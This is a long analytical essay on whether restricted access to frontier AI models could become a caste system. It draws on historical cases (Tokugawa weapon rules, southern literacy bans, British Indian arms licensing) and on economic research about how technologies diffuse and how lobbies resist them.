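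He bases his argument about compute on a comparison with ordinary software. Microsoft can sell another copy of a word processor at almost no cost, so it has good reason to sell to a small country. An AI company needs scarce chips to produce every answer, so serving a new customer may leave less computing capacity for existing ones. Foreign buyers therefore have less bargaining power than they had with older software. The US government might also require American companies to serve American customers first, much as a recent proposal would have given Americans the first chance to buy AI chips.

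Leicht argues that government officials who gain control of access for security reasons will find other uses for it. An intelligence agency might delay a model that could expose the flaws the agency relies on. A president might threaten to withhold models from an ally during a trade dispute.

Events soon supported much of this. GPT-5.6 Sol went to the government, then to approved partners and then to the public, roughly the order he had described. When the government relaxed the June export order, American organisations got Mythos 5 back before foreign ones. But the delays were shorter than he expected. OpenAI released Sol to the public in 13 days, whereas he had thought a new model might take a few months to reach everyone, and that many users would get only limited products until the next generation was on its way.

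The evidence on cost is also mixed. Leicht predicted that a successor to Mythos would cost more, because frontier models had been getting more expensive. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, a token being a short piece of text. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, about a third as much, though the cost of a finished task has probably fallen by less. The cost of compute has not yet priced most users out, though his argument suggested it might.

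Leicht wants to remove the reasons for restricting models instead of simply opposing restrictions. Governments could strengthen their defences so that new models are less dangerous, and companies could build more data centres. American allies could offer cheap energy to American companies that build data centres in their countries, in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. If a company broke the agreement, the host country could cut off the power, and the company would be left with an expensive data centre it couldn't use.

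That plan gives an ally some protection against a company but less against the US government. Anthropic shut down its models within hours of receiving the June letter, and a contract with a foreign government would not have allowed it to disobey. Leicht responds that American companies with large investments abroad would lobby hard against such orders. Their lobbying might shorten a cut-off, but an ally that relied on the models for its own defence could suffer a lot of damage in two weeks.

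### Telling caution from self-interest

A company or government that restricts a model will nearly always cite safety, whatever its motive. Five questions about its conduct help an outsider to judge:

- **Has it published the criteria?** A gatekeeper worried only about misuse loses little by explaining who qualifies. One that wants to favour its friends loses the freedom to do so.
- **Is there an end date?** A date forces the gatekeeper to justify the restriction again or drop it.
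- **Can people appeal?** An appeal lets somebody without the gatekeeper's interests correct a mistake.
- **Does it treat rivals alike?** A dangerous ability is equally dangerous in a competitor's product.
- **Does access widen once the danger is dealt with?** A cautious gatekeeper has no reason to keep people out after that, but one that profits from exclusivity does.

| Restriction | Published criteria | End date | Appeal | Rivals treated alike | Access widened |
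|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April | Partly: purpose and main partners, but few rules for entry | No | None announced | Partly | Yes |
| Export order, June | No | No | None announced | No | Yes, within three weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol preview, June | No | No, only "the coming weeks" | None announced | Unclear | Yes, within two weeks |
| Vetting framework, August | Not by 10 September | Only for the government's early access | The June order creates no enforceable rights | No: selected firms saw it first | Unclear |
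| Anthropic's programme, December | Yes | No | No, but applicants can try again after seven days | Mostly | Yes |

The export order is the hardest to justify, because if the Amazon report described a serious danger, officials should have checked other models for the same weakness before shutting down only Anthropic's. They lifted the order once the company had a new filter, which suggests they did not want a permanent ban. The order could have been a hasty mistake or a punishment, and these facts fit both explanations about equally well. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, which suggests that officials may also have wanted to show they could make it comply.

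Glasswing does better, although Anthropic had commercial reasons for a small launch. It was short of chips, and withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is good publicity. Anthropic also gave the model to Google and Microsoft, which develop their own AI, but this is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks, because both companies sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services and OpenAI was not among the launch partners. Access widened steadily, from about 50 organisations in April to any qualifying individual in December, which is better evidence that caution was a large part of the motive.

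Published criteria can still favour established firms. To test other people's systems with Mythos 5.2, a company needs staff background checks, tightly controlled devices and proof of competence. A small firm without a recognised accreditation must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work for clients. The one-year rule doesn't apply if the firm has recently been publicly credited with discovering a flaw. Requiring such a credit is fairer than requiring a place on a partner list, because a newcomer can earn it through skill.

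A right of appeal is the protection most consistently missing. In June Anthropic argued that the government should block models only through a legal process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Its own programme offers rejected applicants no outside review. They can ask OpenAI for a similar model, so a mistake by one company need not shut a defender out as long as the two decide separately. But if the White House approves both companies' lists, as CNBC reported in July, an applicant it rejects has no other source for the strongest American models.

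## When does restricted access become a caste system?

Access rules come closest to a caste system when they depend on something most people acquire at birth, such as nationality. A small security firm that Anthropic turns away can train its staff, build up a record and apply again. A foreign engineer who lost access under the export order of June 2026 could not regain it that way, because the order was based on nationality.

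### Features that an outsider can check

It is easy to call any inequality a caste system. The word is more useful if it refers to an order with these features:

- People get their rank from their parents, or from something else they cannot change, such as race.
- Law or settled custom enforces the rank, so anyone who ignores it risks punishment or exclusion.
- The rank decides which tools people may use and what work they may do.
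- People can seldom marry, buy or earn their way into a higher rank.

A price tier has few of these features. A £200-a-month subscription is too expensive for most people, but a shop assistant who saves up for it gets the same AI model as a banker. A security clearance depends mainly on conduct. Officials look into an applicant's debts, foreign contacts and criminal record, and someone who fails may pass a few years later. But American clearances are generally open only to citizens, so birth can also affect who is eligible.

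### Swords and guns in Japan

Japan often serves as the example of a warrior caste that kept a dangerous technology from everyone else. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord uniting the country after a century of civil war, ordered farmers to hand over their weapons. The ban covered swords, short swords, bows, spears and firearms, according to Samurai Revolution's *The Haitōrei Edict*. In 1591 he forbade low-ranking samurai to become townsmen or farmers, and farmers to take up trade or crafts, as *Exploring Japanese History* recounts. Some historians think he mainly wanted to keep soldiers and farm workers in their places for his invasion of Korea the next year, but the division between warriors and commoners long outlasted the war. SamuraiWiki's *Sword Hunt* puts the samurai at about 5 per cent of the population and credits these measures with giving them a monopoly on violence for nearly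 300 years.

The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1867, also limited gun-making. The best-known account is *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. In his telling, the government gathered the leading gunsmiths in one town from 1607, required official approval for every order, and then ordered fewer and fewer guns. Kirkus Reviews wrote that year that Perrin had concluded the Japanese gave up guns for more than 200 years after 1637, the only time a society had successfully reversed a technological advance.

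Historians of Japan, including David Howell, have since rejected the claim that guns disappeared. In *Giving Up the Gun?*, Enomoto (2018) collects figures from the records of villages and domains (a domain was one lord's territory). In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Villagers used them mostly against boar, deer and other animals that ate their crops. Rebels fought with guns in a large uprising in 1637–38, yet within about a year of its end a new lord returned 324 confiscated firearms to local villagers.

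The 1588 order's second article mentions only swords and short swords, so the gap between the order and what people actually owned is smaller than it looks. Enomoto concludes that the order's main purpose was to distinguish warriors from farmers. A samurai wore two swords in public, and later rules against commoners carrying long or flashy swords appeared alongside rules about their hairstyles and moustaches. The rules varied from place to place, and in 1633 one lord fined villagers who went out without a short sword.

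Villagers' guns were controlled differently. The domain kept a register, and the village decided who could be trusted with a gun. One village took a gun from a man it considered selfish and gave it to someone else. Villagers risked far more by using a gun in a quarrel than by owning one. An ordinance of 1610 threatened death for everyone in a village that used bows, spears or firearms to fight over land or water.

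In Tokugawa Japan, guns were licensed as farm tools, while the right to wear two swords came with rank. These rules protected the warriors' claim to govern and to use force, even though villagers in some domains had more guns than the warriors did. Rank also limited marriage. Samurai needed their lord's permission to marry, and marriage between samurai and commoners became generally lawful only in 1871. Some rich merchants got around this by persuading a poor samurai family to adopt one of their sons. The right to wear swords ended in 1876, almost three centuries after Hideyoshi's order.

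The case is weak evidence that a ruling caste can stop a technology from improving. Japanese guns changed little during this period, but two centuries without a major war could explain that at least as well as the limits on gunsmiths.

### Reading and writing in the American South

In the American South a child born to an enslaved mother was a slave, whoever the father was. South Carolina banned teaching slaves to write in 1740, the year after an uprising near the Stono River, and set the fine at £100. The law did not ban teaching them to read. Some owners wanted their slaves to read the Bible, but a slave needed a written pass to travel, and anyone who could write could forge one. Frederick Douglass, later a famous opponent of slavery, wrote passes for himself and several friends when they planned an escape in 1836.

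Most of the laws came later and covered reading as well. In 1829 David Walker, a free Black man in Boston, published a pamphlet that called on slaves to resist, and copies soon reached southern ports. Georgia, North Carolina, Louisiana, Virginia and Alabama all passed new restrictions on teaching between 1829 and 1832. North Carolina's legislators wrote that reading and writing tended to produce "insurrection and rebellion", but they let slaves learn arithmetic, which was presumably useful to owners and less useful for spreading calls to resist.

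The penalties in North Carolina also depended on rank. A white person who taught a slave to read faced a fine of $100 to $200 or prison. A free Black person could be whipped for the same offence, and a slave who taught another slave received 39 lashes. Several states also restricted the schooling of free Black people. Because these restrictions were based on race, a man who had bought his freedom still could not lawfully send his children to school.

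The authorities brought few prosecutions and left most of the enforcement to owners and neighbours. One of the few people prosecuted was Margaret Douglass, a white seamstress in Norfolk, Virginia, who went to jail for a month in 1854 for teaching free Black children. Custom could also keep Black people from learning to read where no statute did. Maryland had no general ban, but Frederick Douglass's master in Baltimore ordered his own wife to stop teaching the boy the alphabet. Douglass then gave bread to poor white boys in return for lessons.

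Historians estimate that between 5 and 10 per cent of enslaved people could read by 1860. The literacy bans ended with slavery in 1865, after 125 years in South Carolina and about 35 in most of the other states. Illiteracy among Black Americans over the age of 14 fell from about 80 per cent in 1870 to about 45 per cent in 1900. That is fast for a poor population with badly funded schools, and it suggests that the bans and the customs around them had held back many people who wanted to learn. Of the cases described here, this one fits the definition most completely, because birth fixed the rank, the law reserved a basic tool for the higher rank, and southern states banned marriage between the races, some until 1967.

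### Firearms in British India

British officials disarmed parts of India after the rebellion of 1857. In December 1877 they proposed to require a licence for firearms throughout the country, mainly because they worried about cheap imported guns. The *Abstract of the Proceedings* of the Council of the Governor General of India records that Sir Edward Bayley, who introduced the bill, assured the council that all exemptions under the existing law would continue. These covered Europeans, Americans, Anglo-Indians, and certain chiefs and other Indians chosen by the government. Anyone else who already owned a gun would have three months to get a licence, sell the gun or leave it at a police station. Private owners could sell only to someone entitled to have a gun, and had to tell the police. The bill became the Indian Arms Act of 1878.

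The government eventually conceded that the exemptions were racial. In a March 1919 resolution, reprinted in Roy's *The Indian Arms Act Manual* (1926), it acknowledged that Europeans needed no licence while most Indians had to apply and then wait for enquiries into their "status and character". A month earlier, a minister had promised the House of Commons that new rules would abolish all racial distinctions (Hansard, 1919). The racial exemption ended on 1 January 1920, after more than forty years.

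The new rules favoured a different kind of rank. An Indian could ordinarily get a licence without enquiry if he held a title or a seat on a legislative council, paid at least 1,000 rupees a year in land revenue, or had paid tax for three years on an income of at least 3,000 rupees, which hardly any Indians earned. The government had considered requiring everyone to take out a licence, but it expected those already exempt to resent losing "a valued privilege", so it shortened the list of exemptions instead. Great landholders could still arm a fixed number of retainers.

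This change mattered because a successful Indian merchant could now earn a privilege that had depended on descent. It did much less for a labourer, though the government also told officials to make licences easier to get for farmers with crops or cattle to protect. The licensing system continued for decades after the racial exemption ended. India Code's *The Arms Act, 1959* (1959) repealed the old Act but still required licences.

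The government defended licensing by pointing to gang robbery and riots, in which people used illegal guns. That is a good reason to license firearms, but it cannot explain why a European clerk with no need of a gun was exempt and an Indian farmer was not. A restriction starts to look like caste when people of any rank could cause the danger it is supposed to prevent, but it burdens only some of them.

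### Could access to AI become hereditary?

In Silicon Valley, people who worry about this usually talk about a "permanent underclass". Kyle Chayka described the phrase in the New Yorker as an online joke that reflects a sincere fear. The writer Jasmine Sun reported in the New York Times in April 2026 that most people Sun knew in the AI industry thought the typical person was "screwed". According to Financial Radars' *Op-Ed on AI Raises Fears of a 'Permanent Underclass'* (2026), Sun also noted that "underclass" became popular in the 1960s as a term for workers displaced by automation. American employment has more than doubled since then, so the earlier fear was wrong.

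In the past, owners who accumulated machines also raised wages, because the machines needed workers. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so each extra hammer earned its owner less and made workers scarcer and better paid. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel give the most detailed argument that this would stop once robots could supply the hands. They argue that owners could then keep adding machines without running short of workers, and would eventually receive nearly all income.

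They measure the result with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. After full automation, income would be distributed roughly as productive capital is, and they suggest its coefficient would be perhaps 0.95. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

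Laine expected fortunes to grow at about the same rate, which would keep the ratio between them roughly constant. Trammell and Patel expect larger fortunes to grow faster, because rich people save more and can buy investments that others cannot. Suppose one family has £1 million growing at 20 per cent a year and another has £10,000 growing at 15 per cent. The first family starts with 100 times as much as the second and has about 360 times as much after thirty years. In the United States, the law already creates part of this difference in returns. It generally limits private share offerings to people with a high income, a professional qualification or more than $1 million besides their home, and private companies' share of corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

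Trammell and Patel, like Laine, expect newcomers to stop overtaking old families once AI founds the companies. A child's position would then depend on how much wealth the parents had and how much of it they passed on. The best AI might still be on sale to anyone, like the £1,000 loom licence in the river town, but a person without rich parents would have no way to earn the money to buy it. Marriage would be one of the few routes left, and families could block that too by putting their money in trusts that a spouse cannot touch.

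In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes the premise that labour's share of income would fall to zero, calling that outcome a "knife-edge". It requires either that people have no advantage left in any task, or that capital keeps growing forever without its returns falling too low to attract savings. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because new AI makes old equipment obsolete. If savers want a return of 5 per cent and a machine loses 10 per cent of its value each year, it has to earn 15 per cent to be worth buying, or 45 per cent if it loses 40 per cent. Albrecht therefore thinks capital's share might rise to 60 or 70 per cent and stop there.

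Albrecht's objection is strong against the claim that workers would end up with nothing, but workers can become stuck well before that. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while labour's share of income falls from 60 to 30 per cent, with the same number of workers. Average pay rises fivefold, which would make most people much better off, but income from capital rises 17.5-fold. The ratio of a given owner's income to a worker's would therefore be 3.5 times what it is today, which would make it harder for workers to catch up but would not yet create a caste system.

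Voters could also intervene by taxing large fortunes heavily, as Trammell and Patel propose. They think the public would be more willing to tax inherited wealth than earned wealth. The underclass is unlikely to be permanent in a country where it has the votes and the government can tax the companies, but foreigners who depend on those companies can't vote there, and their own governments can't tax the companies.

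### Nationality and the "permanent periphery"

In 1987 the political theorist Joseph Carens compared citizenship of a rich country to feudal privilege, because people inherit it and it greatly improves their prospects. A rule that reserved frontier AI for one country's citizens would create a similar privilege, even if officials adopted it for security reasons. Most outsiders could not easily gain access by changing citizenship. Only about 4 per cent of people live outside the country where they were born. Becoming a US citizen usually takes at least five years of permanent residence, and most people who would like to try never get the chance.

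The same worry applies to whole countries. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht counts 193 countries with no frontier AI company to tax or regulate. People there might grow richer and still fall steadily behind, with little influence over what the leading countries do. He stresses that this could happen even if AI goes very well for the countries that make it.

Leicht thinks access matters most where AI systems compete directly with each other, as in financial trading or cyberattacks. A bank's defences, for example, have to hold off the best attacker. When Anthropic first gave partners its Mythos model in April 2026, the list included no foreign firms or governments. He thinks the effects of a permanent two-month delay could compound as models become more useful for research and business. That seems right for a bank's cyber defences, but for a school or a local newspaper, a two-month-old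 model should be nearly as good as the newest one.

Trammell and Patel give another reason to expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster by importing machines and know-how that made their plentiful labour more productive. If machines no longer need workers, a large population stops being an advantage. Natural resources would not soon make up for that loss, because they account for only about 5 per cent of the world's income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

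Leicht mainly warns that middle-sized powers could harm themselves through protectionism. A government afraid of being cut off might protect a domestic AI company, and then have to protect every industry that suffers from using worse AI. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later competed abroad successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time. A protected European economy would probably grow more slowly than the countries it had to catch up with.

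"Permanent" is the least convincing part of the phrase. The countries Leicht describes include the Netherlands and South Korea, which make equipment and memory that frontier AI depends on. He also accepts that no economic advantage lasts forever. Anthropic added organisations in more than fifteen countries within two months. The divide between countries would be more like a caste system if a treaty fixed it with a cut-off date, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for nuclear weapons.

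### Approved-user lists that renew themselves

The ribbon-makers of Rouen openly favoured masters' sons, but a list of approved users can become nearly hereditary without any rule about birth. This happens if members find it much easier than outsiders to meet the conditions for staying on. Anthropic's exception for new firms credited with finding a software flaw is fair only while outsiders can find flaws. If the restricted models find most of the important ones, the firms that already have those models will get most of the credit, and newcomers will find it increasingly hard to qualify.

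Firms outlive their staff and can be sold, so a place on an access list could pass to new staff or owners. A company might buy a small approved firm mainly for its access. The lists are too new to show whether this is happening. It would help to know how many members join and leave each year, and how many applicants got in without an existing member's backing.

The lists may also not last. In *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?* (2026), Miho Tanabe of the Daiwa Institute of Research describes a split between AI for the general public and AI for selected users. Tanabe argues that the future of this split depends on how strictly companies and governments control access and how soon comparable models become widely available. Strict control could continue, the two tiers could become unstable, or the restrictions could lose their effect. Tanabe thought the first of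 these situations held in June 2026. A self-renewing list gives its members a lasting advantage only if strict control continues.

### How present arrangements compare

Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* described a hierarchy of AI users in July 2026. Free users were at the bottom, followed by paying users, power users, people with early previews and, at the top, a small group of insiders with models that nobody else could try. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and more than 50 million paying subscribers, or about one subscriber for every eighteen weekly users. Far fewer people used AI agents that can write software or do research with little supervision.

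Most of these levels are open to anyone with money, time or skill. The table compares several current arrangements with the definition and includes the southern literacy laws for reference.

| Arrangement | Rank comes from birth | Law or custom enforces it | Different tools or work | Hard to move up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern literacy laws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paid AI subscriptions | No | No, only price | Somewhat | No |
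| Anthropic's verification programme | No | Company rules | Yes | For some small firms |
| Partner lists approved by the White House | No | Partly | Yes | Unclear, as the criteria are secret |
| Export order of June 2026 | Mostly, through nationality | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it lasted under three weeks |
| American controls on AI chips for China | Partly, through a company's home country | Yes | Yes | Yes for companies, less so for individuals |

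Only the export order came close to having every feature of a caste system, since it barred foreign nationals regardless of their record. The chip controls have lasted much longer, but they apply to companies and places. A Chinese engineer who moves to California can work with the best chips, though further export rules apply to the most sensitive technology.

The strongest objection to calling restricted access a caste system is that AI has spread to so many people so quickly. OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026, and most of them pay nothing. Nearly half of American adults use chatbots, according to Axios. The price of a given level of capability is falling steeply. The public version of Anthropic's best model is nearly as good as the restricted one for most work, whereas slaveholders in the American South generally tried to keep slaves from learning to read at all.

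Axios notes that most Americans who use chatbots do so for basic searches, and that even free access does little for people who don't know what to do with it. Teaching and practice can reduce this lack of skill. Axios compares it to electricity, which in 1930 reached nearly 90 per cent of American urban homes and about 10 per cent of farms. Federal loans helped to close that gap, and by the mid-1950s more than nine farms in ten had power. The cost of running wires had kept farmers from getting electricity, and once somebody paid it, no law or rule of birth excluded them.

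The number of people who use AI is much weaker evidence about who holds wealth and political power. The villagers of Matsumoto had five times as many guns as the warriors who ruled them, but their status stayed the same. Similarly, a billion people could have excellent AI while shares in the companies that make it, and the right to vote on how those companies behave, pass mainly from parents to children.

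## How long can resistance delay a shift in power, and what ends it?

The restrictions described so far lasted anywhere from thirteen days, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to almost three centuries, for the samurai's right to wear two swords. These cases are memorable because they are unusual, so they are a poor guide to how long resistance normally delays a shift in power. Economists have tried to measure the effect of resistance by comparing how fast many technologies spread through many countries. They counted machines in use but did not track who governs, so their figures cover only the first step in a shift in power.

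### What lobbies do to a new technology

Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, followed twenty technologies, from spinning machines to mobile phones, over two centuries in 23 countries, nearly all of them rich and industrial. There is no record of what canal owners, for example, paid legislators in 1850, so Comin and Hobijn looked for a pattern that lobbying would produce and other causes would not.

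Suppose two new machines reach a country whose legislators take bribes. One is 30 per cent better than the machine it replaces. A rule that raised its cost by half would keep customers with the old machine, so the old machine's makers have good reason to bribe legislators to pass such a rule. The other new machine is a hundred times better than the one it replaces. Customers would buy it despite the rule, so a bribe would be wasted. In a country where legislators are hard to bribe, both machines should spread quickly.

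| | New technology slightly better than the old | New technology far better than the old |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators easy to influence | Slow spread | Fast spread |
| Legislators hard to influence | Fast spread | Fast spread |

If bad government slowed technology for a reason other than lobbying, such as poor schools or weak banks, it should slow machines whether or not they have a close competitor. Comin and Hobijn therefore blame lobbying only for the extra delay to machines that have one.

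They used historical studies of performance to sort the technologies by whether each had a close predecessor. The telegraph cut the time to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, so they treated it as having none. The telephone was less than three times as fast as the telegraph at comparable tasks, so they counted the telegraph as its close predecessor. They judged how easy a country's legislators were to influence from four features: how democratic the country was, whether the military ran it, how well its courts worked, and how freely its legislature could act.

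All four features had the predicted effect. In their 2005 working paper, Comin and Hobijn estimated that the effect of lobbying was equal to about half of the variation between countries in the spread of technologies with a close predecessor. The most persuasive result is that technologies with a close competitor spread more slowly where legislatures were free, even though free legislatures usually go with good government. This is what we would expect if a free legislature is more worth bribing. The result for courts was weaker and disappeared in several stricter tests. When Comin and Hobijn relied only on changes within each country over time, the effects of democracy and military rule fell by about half.

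One comparison of railway building in four countries separates the effect of autocracy from the effect of existing waterways. China and Belgium had good waterways, while Portugal and Switzerland had few or none. China and Portugal were autocratic, and Belgium and Switzerland were not. If autocracy alone explained the delay, China should have lagged Belgium about as much as Portugal lagged Switzerland, but it fell much further behind. In 1899 China had 829 km of railway, while Portugal, with about a hundredth of the land, had almost three times as much. Chinese boat owners had opposed the railways, as had officials who profited from shipping the rice tax by canal. Opponents blew up bridges and withheld permits.

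The Chinese case is weaker evidence than the statistics from the 23 countries, which do not include China. In 1877 the Chinese government bought the country's first commercial railway and tore it up. Boatmen had reason to welcome this, but the government had its own reasons for doing it. A British firm had built the line without permission, and officials also feared that railways would help foreign armies and merchants.

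The study also leaves out most of the resistance described in earlier sections. It covers producers who compete with a new product, so it cannot measure the effect of a tsar who fears revolution. Industrial robots are the only technology in it that Comin and Hobijn class as labour-saving, so it reveals little about resistance from dockworkers or lawyers. It also cannot show that resistance always fails in the end, because their model assumes that it does. Their list contains only technologies that became important, which excludes any that lobbies blocked permanently.

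### How long technologies take to arrive

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given country. A draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), covering 15 technologies and 166 countries, put the average lag at 47 years. The published version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) put it at 45. Lags varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years in the draft.

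In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to mobile networks and green energy and found an average of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
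| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Newer technologies clearly arrive sooner, but the table makes the change look bigger than it is. Fink and his colleagues date 4G from its commercial launch, but solar power from a laboratory cell that was decades away from being affordable. Their data end in 2023, so a technology launched in 2009 cannot yet show a lag of fifty years, however many countries still lack it. Better evidence that technologies are arriving sooner is that lags were already shrinking in the nineteenth century, long before digital technology.

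Much of the lag in adopting a technology has nothing to do with resistance. A country may lack the electricity to run a machine, the mechanics to repair it or the money to buy it. In Fink and colleagues' figures, differences between technologies, taken alone, account for about 58 per cent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for about 28 per cent. Resistance by incumbents could still explain part of the 58 per cent, because some technologies are much easier to keep out than others.

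A technology can also arrive soon after its invention and still reach few people, so an incumbent who can't keep a machine out of the country may still be able to keep it scarce. Developing countries use a typical technology about 53 per cent as intensively as rich ones. Among technologies invented before 1990, the newer ones reached developing countries sooner, but the gap in how much people used them was wider.

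### Three ways to bend an adoption curve

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches showed that the share of American corn acreage planted with hybrid seed followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the last farmers came round. The usual formula for such a curve is

share of adopters = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))).

Here K is the share of people who will ever adopt, r is the growth rate, t is the year, and m is the year in which half of the eventual adopters have the technology.

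When K is 100 per cent, adoption takes about 4.4/r years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. Over that time the ratio of adopters to non-adopters rises 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1. The ratio grows exponentially at the rate r, so this takes ln 81 ÷ r years, and ln 81 is about 4.4. If r is 0.22, the rise takes about twenty years.

Each of the three strategies mainly affects a different part of the formula. A stockpile postpones the start, because nobody else has the technology until a rival buys or invents it. A licence that takes years to earn lowers r. A caste rule lowers K, because most people can never qualify. The illustrative figures below assume a ten-year stockpile, a restriction that halves r, and a caste rule that admits a fifth of the population.

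| | 10% have it | 50% have it | 90% have it | Share in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resistance | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | 90% |
| Stockpile | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | 50% |
| Restriction | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 60 | 25% |
| Caste rule | Year 20 | Never | Never | 18% |

In year 20, a tenth of the population has the technology under all three forms of resistance, so an observer could not predict the outcome from that share. Ten years later, the three cases look very different.

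Resistance also lasts longer than the delay it causes. Suppose a revolution in year 30 abolishes every rule, and the technology then spreads at its normal rate. The country with the restriction reaches 90 per cent adoption in year 45, and the one with the caste rule in year 47. Thirty years of enforcement has delayed adoption by fifteen years in the first country and seventeen in the second. The delay would be shorter if people who had been waiting rushed to adopt, and longer if they first had to build schools or roads.

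How long the caste rule protects the incumbents depends on how many people must have the technology before they can mount a challenge. If it takes half the population, the rule protects the incumbents for as long as it stands, but if an organised tenth is enough, it protects them for only ten years.

The curve describes whether people have a technology better than it describes how much they use it. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, finds that technologies no longer follow the curve once the amount of use is included. A household with one light bulb and a factory with a thousand motors both count as having electricity, but only the factory's owner gains much power over other people from it.

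### Competition between states

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed an explanation, which he calls military–economic adaptationism, for why societies so often seem to have no choice about technology. A community can refuse a machine, but if a neighbouring state adopts it and becomes richer or better armed, the community has to follow or risk losing its trade or its independence. Over centuries and across the world, the surviving states are mostly those that adapted, even though each decision was free. *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), which Dafoe wrote with Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel, applies the idea to how states organise themselves internally.

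Russia's change of course after the Crimean War fits this account well. If it is right, competition ends resistance only when something tests the state, such as a war. A government that faces a dangerous war once in fifty years can refuse a useful technology for most of that time without learning how much the refusal has weakened it. For example, guns hardly changed during the long peace of Tokugawa Japan.

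Japan in the 1930s is harder to explain. Soldiers controlled the government from 1932 and spent most of the next thirteen years preparing for war or fighting one, so they should have wanted the best equipment. Yet Comin and Hobijn describe how the government limited foreign investment in telecommunications, partly because Japanese manufacturers had lobbied for the limits. Japan had nearly caught up with France in telephones per head before the soldiers took over, but it then fell behind again and did not catch up until about 1960. War damage and shortages must explain part of this. But the government also had a military reason to prefer inferior equipment made at home, since foreign suppliers could stop selling to Japan.

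Competition between states can therefore strengthen some restrictions. It pushes a government to acquire a technology for its army and industry, but not necessarily to let its citizens have it. A ruler who expects a war has good reason to build railways, but that doesn't give him a reason to let strikers use them. Rivalry is most effective against outright refusal to adopt a technology, and much less effective when rulers adopt it and keep control of it themselves.

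Governments can also agree to hold back together, as most have done with nuclear weapons, but a single cheat can bring the competition back.

### Defection and substitutes

Incumbents within a country face the same difficulty. They do best as a group by keeping an agreement, but each could gain by breaking it alone. Suppose ten cement makers agree to limit their output, and each earns £10 million a year. A firm that breaks the agreement alone could earn £16 million, but if all ten break it, each earns £6 million.

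Japanese cement makers formed a cartel in 1924, and in 1932 it raised the share of capacity that members had to leave idle to 55 per cent. A few companies with more modern machinery, including two that Comin and Hobijn name as Onada and Oita, had the most to gain from running at full capacity, so they left. The cartel appealed to the government, and in December 1934 the minister of commerce and industry forced the companies that had left to accept the limits and give up their plans to expand.

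The members with the best technology are the most likely to defect, and they are also the ones the others most need to restrain. The cartel survived because it could call on the state. An agreement among firms or towns without state backing is much more fragile, as the guild masters of Normandy found when cotton manufacturing moved a few miles away.

A substitute can end resistance without anyone defecting, because it gives outsiders another route to the same ability. In many poor countries, for example, a state monopoly owned the telephone wires, and people waited years for a connection. Mobile networks needed no wire to the house, and governments often licensed several companies to run them. Estimates by Fink and colleagues imply that developing countries have used fixed telephones only about 28 per cent as intensively as rich countries, compared with 135 per cent for 4G.

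That comparison overstates the newer technology's reach, because the 4G figure counts everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone. The figure for mobile phones themselves is 43 per cent. Mobile networks weakened the monopoly on wires, but they did not make phones affordable for poor people. A new owner can also control a substitute technology, as some mobile operators went on to do, so the public does not necessarily gain when the incumbent loses.

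### How far behind the open models are

When an AI company withholds its best model, the nearest substitute is an open-weight model. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about a year. In late 2025, using a score that combines many tests, it put the average lag at about three months. A more recent British government analysis found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities. The studies measured different abilities, so the figures do not show whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

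Outsiders can also fall further behind in ability while their lag in months stays the same. Suppose open models are always six months behind. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, the frontier model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the open one can. If it doubles every four months, the ratio is 2.8.

Distillation helps to keep the lag short. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also reported training a much smaller open model on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. The small model then solved 73 per cent of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition. When the researchers instead trained the same small model by trial and error, as they had trained R1, it solved 47 per cent and cost more to train.

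DeepSeek allowed others to copy R1 by training on its outputs, but most frontier companies forbid this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A company can make such copying harder by checking customers' identities and hiding a model's reasoning. To prevent it completely, the company would have to sell nobody access, and then it would earn nothing from the model.

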